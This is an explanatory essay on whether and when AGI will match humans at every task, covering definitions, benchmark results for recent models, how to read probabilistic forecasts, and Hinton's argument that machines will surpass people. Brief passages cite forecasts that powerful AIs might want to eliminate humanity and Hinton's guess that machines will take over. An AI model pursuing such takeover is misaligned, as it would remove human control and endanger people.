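# Whether and when artificial general intelligence will match or exceed humans at every task

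## What artificial general intelligence is, and how to read a forecast of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would match or exceed humans at most or all tasks. Several companies say their goal is to build it. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks that AI will exceed human intelligence and that the only open question is when. Some researchers disagree that it will, and those who agree give dates decades apart.

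Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 while discussing what fully automated military production and operations would mean. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel reintroduced it around 2002 and popularized it. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does one kind of job, sometimes far better than any person. A chess program can beat the world champion but be unable to fill in a tax form. A general system would apply what it knows from one field to another and handle problems that nobody designed it for.

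Superintelligence lies further out: AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. A system that was merely as good as a competent accountant, a competent programmer and so on through the professions would count as AGI on many definitions without outdoing the best person in any of them. (Definitions differ on which tasks and which humans to count, and the dates move with them.)

### How present systems work

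Nearly all of today's leading systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is a single number, which feeds the units in the next layer. The weights are the adjustable part, and a large model has billions of them.

Training sets the weights; programmers don't write them by hand. A computer runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would shrink or enlarge the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks it. After an enormous number of repetitions with fresh examples, the errors become small. So engineers choose the data, the target and the size of the network, but they have to test the result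 to find out what it can do, which is why so much of the argument about AGI relies on test scores.

A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. For example, training raises the probability that the model predicts "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, which are among the fields where scores have risen fastest.

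The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from over 30 countries, finds that improvements in AI models increasingly come from work done after the initial training. This work includes further training and giving a model more computing power when it answers, so that it can write out intermediate steps first. Larger initial training runs also continue to help.

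An AI agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running code or opening a web page, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to decide what to do next. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. By late November 2026 these included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The PYMNTS article *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* places Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of test results.

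### How capable they are

Scores have climbed steeply on FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems) from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, began with 50 problems. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each spending some weeks on a small piece of research and turning the result into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a specialist would need multiple days to answer the upper-end questions. A model may reason at length and run code, but must then submit a short program that returns the answer. It earns one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

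QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that every problem had been solved by at least one AI. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution came close to his own.

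The two figures come from different problem sets, though. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. It repaired 12 Tier 4 problems and dropped 7, leaving 43. Faulty problems can lower scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a case from January 2026 in which the grading program had been rejecting correct answers from five model versions. So part of the rise from 5% to 97.6% comes from repairs to the benchmark.

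The intermediate scores help show how much of the gain came from correcting the problems. On the original problems, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 19% and GPT-5.2 Pro 31%, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%. On the corrected problems, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Only the jump from 38% to 75% combines better models with better problems. The rises from 5% to 38% and from 75% to 97.6% each happened on essentially one set of problems, and they are large enough to show that the improvement is real.

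OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it, so a reader might also worry that its models have memorised some answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a partial check. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions, and Epoch kept back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 it did not. With so few problems the gap could easily be chance, but memorisation would tend to produce a gap in the opposite direction.

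None of this means that AI has finished with mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, assembled 68 problems that no mathematician had solved as of August 2026, and required a full proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, which is two problems. (Two open problems is still a remarkable number for a machine working alone.)

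Humanity's Last Exam covers a much wider range of academic subjects, with questions written by experts, and frontier models are further from a perfect score on it. In the table that accompanies OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scores 57.2% with tools and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%. OpenAI had no motive to overstate a rival's score, so the order is probably right. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the method behind the index that Claude Fable 5.2 leads, already lists the exam among legacy tests and now uses a version called HLE-Diamond.

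The same model nearly clears a research-level mathematics test but misses four in ten questions on a broad one. Researchers call this an uneven or "jagged" ability profile, and it extends to very simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answer 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model has to get a question and its close variants right every time, the average for those five falls to 85.8%, which is fine for a quiz but might not be for a job that somebody wants to hand over without supervision. Most of the wrong answers, across all the models tested, involve reading images.

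At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Live Science reports in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that independent evaluators dispute that. The two sides can agree on every score above and still disagree, because no benchmark has a set score that counts as AGI, so a forecaster has to choose one.

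### Reading a forecast

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI in *My AI Opinions* (2026) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His definition leaves out manual work and a tenth of knowledge-work jobs, so even a perfect forecast of AGI in this sense would not be a forecast of when machines will match people at everything.

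The middle number is his median, 2034, the year by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Reporting this as "Alexander predicts AGI in 2034" would be a mistake, because he gives only a 25% chance that it arrives from 2028 to 2034, an average of less than 4% per year.

Half of his probability falls between 2027 and 2045, a quarter falls earlier, and a quarter falls later or never. That middle half extends seven years before the median and eleven years after it, and the last quarter has no end date. For someone deciding whether to prepare now, the 25% chance by 2027 matters more than the median, and two forecasters with the same median can give very different probabilities for 2027.

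Alexander bases his early dates on trends in the length of task that AI can complete. He thinks AI could bring AGI sooner than those trends suggest by speeding up AI research, though he calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his model. In his view, AGI would come later if a shortage of computing power slowed progress around 2028, if the top of the human range proved harder to reach than the bottom, or if the lack of continuous learning proved a real obstacle. The probability he gives to dates after 2045 mostly allows for his being "fundamentally wrong about everything".

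With a spread like this, the median moves later if AGI doesn't arrive early. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI. The first 25 points of probability are gone, and the remaining 75 must be rescaled to total 100. The chance of arrival by 2034 becomes 25/75, or one third. The new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance of arrival, which is about 2039 or 2040 on a straight line between 2034 and 2045. The median has moved by more than five years, although Alexander has learned only that AGI did not come early. A later median doesn't by itself refute a forecaster. But a rival who had put 2% on arrival by the end of 2027 would deserve somewhat more trust afterwards, having given 98% to what happened, compared with Alexander's 75%.

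A group's median forecast is its middle answer. If three people answer 2030, 2040 and 2100, the median is 2040, which doesn't show how widely they disagree. It also matters whether they reached their answers independently. Alexander says that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sides with the later of its members' dates, so his forecast adds only a little evidence to theirs.

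A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else holds, and changing the condition can change the number drastically. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander considers the first AIs powerful enough that humans could no longer stop them. He puts the chance that they would want to eliminate humanity at 50% if companies took only the safety measures that ordinary business incentives encourage, and at 20% given the effort that companies make now. Quoting either number without its condition misstates his view.

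An unconditional forecast is the average of the conditional forecasts, each weighted by the probability of its condition. For example, a forecaster might give AGI by 2034 a 60% chance if governments leave development alone and a 20% chance if they halt it for some years. If she thinks a halt has a 25% chance, her overall forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Someone who compares her 60% with another person's unconditional 50% will think the two forecasters disagree when they may not.

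### Existing and being in use

Alexander's 2034 date is for when a system exists that could do the jobs. He separately forecasts the "diffusion gap", which he defines as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing at least half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Adding the two medians suggests wide use in the mid-2040s, but this is only a rough guide, since the sum of two medians is not necessarily the median of the total.

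He bases his ten-year figure on a comparison with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to present in most jobs, and on signs that AI is spreading faster. Bengio and colleagues agree that it is. They count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, with over half the population using AI in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But that count includes people who ask a chatbot for a recipe, so it is weak evidence of how soon AI will take over half of anyone's work.

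Regulation could lengthen the gap, and it accounts for nearly all of the probability Alexander gives to a gap of more than ten years. On the other hand, a company that adopts computers has to hire people to install and secure them, whereas AGI could install itself. Alexander also gives a 50% chance that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in 90% of fields less than four years after AGI. That is less than ten years, so in most of the futures he imagines, AI surpasses those geniuses before AI of ordinary human ability has finished spreading through the world's offices.

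## What "matching humans at every task" would mean

Hinton defines AGI more broadly than Alexander does. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd quotes Hinton as requiring AI to match people at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do". Neither definition includes manual work such as plumbing. Hinton could therefore be right about AGI while machines are still worse than people at many tasks, so a claim about *every* task needs a stricter definition than his.

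Any such definition has to specify which tasks count, which humans the machine must match, and under what conditions. The tasks might be only mental ones, anything people are paid to do, or physical work as well. The choice of humans matters because beating a randomly chosen adult at contract law is much easier than beating a lawyer, and, as Todd points out, employers mostly hire specialists. The conditions include whether a person may help the machine, whether it has to be cheaper than a worker, and whether it must already be in use.

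Six definitions show how far these choices can differ. Legg and another AI researcher, Marcus Hutter, proposed a measure called universal intelligence in 2007. In 2023 Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a grading scheme called "Levels of AGI". OpenAI wrote a definition into its charter. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) come from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and from generalists with good forecasting records, measures AI against a professional who is better than nine in ten of their colleagues.

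| Definition | Which tasks | Which humans | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Reaching goals in any environment a computer could simulate | None | None on cost or use |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", with no skill level given | Highly autonomous |
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Unaided, better and cheaper; possible, though not necessarily in use |
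| FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers | The same as for HLMI |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | The median skilled adult | Ability is enough; use is not required |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Every mainly non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional | Must do better than that professional |

Legg and Hutter's measure has no human in it at all. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and their formula adds up how well an agent π does in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

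Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The formula also sets no threshold for calling an agent "general", so it can rank systems in principle but can't show whether AGI has arrived.

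Among the other definitions, swapping "most" for "every" could delay the date by a very long time. A company could satisfy OpenAI's charter with just over half of economically valuable work, and the rest could include everything that is hardest to automate. HLMI arrives only when machines beat human workers at the last and most awkward task. (The wording matters in odd ways, too. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so HLMI ought to bring FAOL with it, yet researchers in the surveys give FAOL much later dates.)

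"Levels of AGI" grades the depth of a system's ability separately from its breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), list the thresholds for depth: the 50th percentile of skilled adults for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert", the 99th for "Virtuoso", and better than every human for "Superhuman". Systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", one grade below "Competent". Breadth has just two values, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five levels of breadth instead. Their objection seems right to the extent that the hard question about current models is how general they are, which two values can't show.

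Test conditions can change a result even when the machine and the person stay the same. One of Todd's readers objects that a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more still with software, so "human level" depends on which tools the person has. Conditions also affect machines' results. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 under the standard rules but 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

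### Ten abilities, ten points each

Most of these definitions are hard to test because nobody has a list of all non-physical tasks or a way to score them. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues try to solve this by drawing on tests psychologists give people. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in mental tasks, and turn this into a score from 0% to 100%.

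The method starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it with factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for groups of tests, such as memory tests, on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The tests in a group probably draw on a shared ability. One version of the map has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and form ten categories from the rest.

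Each category is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for instance, has 4 points for linking previously unrelated things (such as a face and a name), 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for remembering things exactly. A person gives the AI tasks of each kind, judges whether it can do them, and adds up the points. The method uses some existing sets of questions but has no complete official exam, so two graders might disagree. Companies sometimes train models on material very close to a test's questions, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar but distinct ones.

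| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's grocery list | 0 | 0 |
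| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it couldn't process images or sound. Another 13 came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. Everyday use doesn't change a model's weights, so whatever it picks up in a conversation is lost afterwards unless another program saves it and feeds it back in.

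Developers do this, or they paste an entire project into the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't accept them as a substitute for memory, because they expect them to break down on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Whether the workarounds should count depends on what the definition is for. An employer wouldn't care whether a model remembers a client through its weights or through a file of notes, as long as the work gets done, and people keep notes too. A definition based on jobs should therefore count a workaround that succeeds, and a model could meet that definition of AGI with a low score on memory.

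The totals also depend on giving each ability equal weight, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is one choice among many. The weights don't affect a total of 100%, which requires full marks in every ability, but they do affect lower totals such as 57%. A model could score 90% overall with zero on memory storage and still be useless for a job that takes a month to learn. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the ten scores as well as the total.

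*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits the method with one clear advantage. Its list of abilities was fixed in advance, so a model can't pass by excelling at a favourable few. But the framework also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at every step. A more basic gap is the lack of robust comparisons with human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a different list of mental abilities, makes this criticism of existing efforts. A system could get full marks for reading without anyone having checked how educated adults perform on the same questions.

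No score for a 2026 model seems to have been published. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, with tools and a way to save notes, would beat GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would get full marks everywhere. Astra would presumably do better still. The 57% score is for a model from August 2025, so it doesn't measure the state of AI in late 2026.

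### Whether any intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, thinks the whole exercise is misconceived. On a podcast in December 2025, he argued that people use "general" to mean human-level, although human intelligence is highly specialised (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Humans are poor at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Computers could do calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can. On this view, people feel general because they don't notice the problems they can't think about.

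Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would be good at every possible problem. Hassabis accepts that no finite system can be universal, since it has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he considers a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains come close to this. He finds it remarkable that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, could invent chess and the 747.

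LeCun and his co-authors replied in a later paper, which The Decoder also covered, that the brain handles only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems. A simple count shows this is true. There are 2^400, or about 10^120, possible pictures made of 20 by 20 dots, each black or white. If a "problem" is any rule that sorts these pictures into two piles, there are 2^(2^400) problems, because each picture can go in either pile. A brain or computer that stores B bits can hold at most 2^B different rules, and B is nowhere near 10^120, which is far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

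But almost all of those rules are random lists that nobody would want to learn. A system could fail to learn nearly all of them and still do everything that people do, so the count is no obstacle to AGI under most of the table's definitions. Hassabis's argument is also weak, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could compute anything computable too, and that wouldn't make it intelligent. A brain differs from a laptop in how well it learns from limited experience, which neither man's theoretical argument addresses.

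The dispute does rule out reading "every task" as every possible problem, since nothing, including humans, could ever meet that standard. Whether AI will be able to do every task that some human can do is still an open question. Accepting the concept doesn't require believing that AGI is here. Hassabis, for example, said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026).

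### A juror, a plumber and a nurse

AI Impacts tells the researchers it surveys to ignore any respect in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted onto a jury. A machine could therefore count as matching a juror even if no court let it serve, provided it could weigh testimony and argue about it as well as a person does. This would be hard to test, because most verdicts can't be checked against a known correct answer. Jury service is also unusual among jobs in that society picks adults for it more or less at random, so there is no "90th-percentile professional" to compare the machine with.

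The definitions differ much more on plumbing. "Levels of AGI" and the Forecasting Research Institute leave it out, and so do Hendrycks and colleagues, apart from the reasoning needed to find a leak. HLMI and FAOL include it. OpenAI's charter counts plumbing as economically valuable work, but a company's AI could fail at all the manual trades and still outperform humans at "most" such work. So two people who agree about everything AI will do over the next 20 years could still give dates for "AGI" decades apart if they define it differently and expect robotics to lag behind software.

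Nursing is harder to classify because it mixes many kinds of task. A nurse checks doses, writes notes, notices that a patient looks worse than an hour ago, finds a vein, and turns someone over in bed. A machine might do the first two better than any nurse and be unable to attempt the last. It would get partial credit under a definition that counts tasks, but none under one that counts occupations until it could do the whole job. It is also unclear whether nursing is "mainly non-physical". Some patients will want a person to sit with them for comfort, and if they would turn down a machine that behaved in exactly the same way, their objection has nothing to do with the machine's ability.

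The same is true of work that people value because a human did it. Chess programs have beaten every human for years, but people still pay to watch human champions. Todd sets aside such tasks, giving certain types of art as an example, and AI Impacts' instruction has the same effect. The exclusion looks reasonable, since no machine can produce a painting by a human and machines would otherwise fail by definition. A workable definition of "every task" would cover every task whose result people can judge without knowing who or what did it. That would include plumbing, most of nursing, and a juror's reasoning, but not the human authorship of a painting.

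The exclusion makes this definition less useful for predicting employment, though. If half of all patients insisted on human nurses, machines could match humans at every task in this sense while many nurses kept their jobs.

### Whether AGI already exists

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued in a February 2026 *Nature* comment that it does. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and then ask what people require of each other before calling someone intelligent. According to Johnson, of the University of California San Diego, they conclude that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, or a human-like way of thinking.

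Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation at the level of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In one such test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think current language models meet the first two, and point out that hardly any humans reach the third.

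They also reply to several objections. They don't think inventing facts disqualifies a model, because people misremember things too. A lack of autonomy doesn't disqualify it either, they argue, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never started a conversation. They also don't think intelligence requires a body, and give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

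Tim Maudlin was one of several philosophers who disagreed in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He pointed out that a gigantic table listing a good reply to every possible message would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. If he is right, good answers alone can't prove that a machine thinks. This matters less for forecasting when machines will match humans at a task, because that question is about results, which the table would produce.

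Daniel Story's objection does bear on the forecast. He argued that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss bodily skills as a human-centred demand. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because a person can be generally intelligent and know nothing about law, medicine or welding, so a model might meet the first standard and still be far from matching humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Comparing models with individuals also tends to hide the fact that a person who knows no welding could learn it over the next year and remember it afterwards. The zeros for memory storage suggest that models were weakest at this kind of lasting learning.

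The claim by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is more recent and less precise. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said at Astra's launch, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. OpenAI has not officially called the model AGI, Horne (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Days earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Brockman described his standard more clearly in an earlier interview, when he put himself at "70 to 80% there". He described an AGI that would still be uneven but could handle almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports. That standard is much narrower than the one in OpenAI's charter, which also counts physical work.

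Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, set an even lower bar. According to R&D World, he declared AGI achieved because an AI agent could create an app that goes viral and is briefly worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. After Astra's launch he again said that AGI had arrived, this time without defining it, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Both men sell products that become more attractive if people believe AGI has arrived, so their verdicts deserve some skepticism. The bigger problem is that we can infer almost nothing from them about what AI can do.

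The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of current AI, thinks that Astra falls short. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it impressive and probably a genuine advance. He expects it to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. His definition from 2022, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes in a list of many, requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Reliability makes this a demanding test, given how much less dependable Kelly and colleagues found the leading models across variants of an easy question. (Marcus is also a co-author of the Hendrycks paper, so he has put his name to a test that Astra could one day pass.)

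ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, doesn't regard Astra's near-perfect score on the test as proof of AGI, because the test's games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most of life. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, did call Astra the best model it had ever tested, Live Science reports.

Astra easily meets the standard of Chen and colleagues, since weaker models already did. It may also meet Brockman's, but it probably doesn't meet the one in OpenAI's charter. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with many steps. These percentages aren't comparisons with human workers, so they can't alone settle whether Astra meets the charter's standard, but an employer would hesitate to replace a competent clerk with a system that scores 41% on workflows. The charter also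 counts jobs that a computer can't do at all.

Astra is further from meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which it fails if it trails the top tenth of practitioners in even one office profession. It clearly doesn't meet HLMI or FAOL, because both cover physical work such as mending a pipe, which it can't do. Nobody has yet graded Astra on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, but it is unlikely to get full marks for long-term memory.

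The hardest case to judge is "Competent AGI," which requires Astra to match the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks. Astra is well past that in mathematics and programming. Before it appeared, Todd listed things at which models were still worse than almost everyone: running a project that lasts more than a couple of days, navigating simple websites, dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, and learning from more than about a week of experience. Astra's computer-use score suggests that websites are now much less of a problem. If the other weaknesses have also improved, Astra might already qualify, though it almost certainly wouldn't if "Competent" required matching people at every non-physical task.

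## The argument that the question is when, not whether

Lifeboat Foundation's *Godfather of AI Says There’s an Expert Consensus* reports that in May 2024 Hinton told the BBC programme Newsnight that almost every AI expert he knew believed AI would exceed human intelligence, and that "it's just a question of when". This is a claim about other people's beliefs, which surveys can check. Hinton shares the belief but often states it more cautiously. In an October 2023 talk covered in University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he said that machines would become much more intelligent than people and take over, then called this "my best guess and I hope I'm wrong". Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026) reports that when Hinton was asked in August 2026 about AI in ten years' time, he replied that "nobody really has a clue". Someone can be confident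 that AI will overtake us while being unsure about everything else, but they still need reasons for that confidence.

Hinton's lectures and interviews contain the makings of an argument with three premises:

1. A physical mechanism, the brain, produces human intelligence, so a machine could match it.
2. The human level is not a ceiling, so a machine could also go beyond it.
3. People will keep building more capable systems.

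If all of this is true, machines will surpass humans sooner or later. The claim that people will keep building is the most doubtful, because it depends on what people choose to do as well as what is possible.

### Whether a machine could match a brain

Hinton's case for this is brief. He doesn't think there is anything about people "that the AIs won't get in the end", according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The philosopher David Chalmers gives two fuller arguments in *The Singularity* (2010).

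His emulation argument begins with the claim that the brain is a machine, meaning that its parts obey physical laws. People will eventually be able to simulate it in enough detail to reproduce roughly how it behaves. A simulation that behaved roughly as a person does would be human-level AI. His evolutionary argument begins with the fact that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers can plan ahead, so they should be able to do the same much faster.

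The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, we would find ourselves on that planet, because the others would have no one to observe them. Our existence therefore proves that intelligence is possible, but it is poor evidence of how much luck its evolution required. Shulman and Bostrom examine this problem in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), and Chalmers himself allows that evolution may have relied on luck, or on a history too complex for anyone to repeat.

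The emulation argument avoids the problem by starting from a brain that already works. People who think a nonphysical mind controls the brain will reject the argument's first step. Chalmers considers only behaviour, which suits a question about which tasks machines can do and avoids the separate dispute over whether a simulated brain would really think.

### Whether the human level is a ceiling

Hinton expects machines to go further than people mainly because digital minds can pool what they learn. In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he points out that a digital program is separate from the hardware, so thousands of computers can run exactly the same network. By contrast, a brain's connection strengths suit its own neurons and would be useless in another head, so what a person knows dies with them.

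The pooling itself is simple arithmetic. Developers start n identical copies of a network and give each one different data. Each copy works out how it would like to change every weight w, and then all the copies adopt the average change:

new w = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ) / n

If training on its own data would raise a weight by 0.04 in one copy and lower it by 0.02 in another, both copies raise it by the average, 0.01. This works because the copies are identical, so a given weight does the same job in each. Afterwards every copy has learned something from all the data. In a Hobart lecture summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Hinton imagines 10,000 copies that each look at a different part of the internet. A single copy would need about 27 years to read what 10,000 copies read in a day.

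A teacher can pass on knowledge only by saying and showing things, and the pupil adjusts the connections in his own brain until his answers resemble hers. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits, whereas two copies of a neural network can share a billion bits, ten million times as much, by averaging their connection strengths.

Hinton's figure varies between talks. It is "millions of times" in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (June 2025) and "billions of times" in another talk that Stellar Moments summarises. The size of the network probably explains the difference. In a podcast clip, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he assumes a trillion connections and about a trillion bits, which makes the ratio ten billion.

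All of these ratios exaggerate the advantage, because they measure bits rather than useful knowledge. Most of the bits in an averaging step change a weight only slightly. A message as short as "The bridge ahead has collapsed" can save a driver's life, because the driver already knows what bridges are for.

Pooling also explains breadth of knowledge better than other abilities. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-5 got nearly full marks for general knowledge but none for long-term memory storage. Companies pool weight changes during training, not during everyday use, so information a copy gains during a week's work at one firm doesn't automatically reach the other copies.

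Hinton also compared chatbots with the brain in a 2023 interview with *60 Minutes*, which Digital Scholarship quotes. The biggest chatbots then had about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot knows far more than any person. He infers that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". That may be true per connection, but a child learns more from each word. The chatbot got its knowledge by processing far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that.

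Hinton only has to show that the human level isn't a limit, not that digital networks learn better in every way. A brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, while a data centre has neither restriction. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit the upper bound on intelligence. Machines are already well past the human level at some tasks, such as chess and Go.

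A model that learns by predicting human text might still get stuck near the level of the people who wrote it. Hinton responds with the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that began by copying expert moves and overtook the experts once it generated its own games to learn from. He expects language models to improve in a similar way, by reasoning from their beliefs until they reach a contradiction, which shows that something needs correcting. They can find these contradictions without new data.

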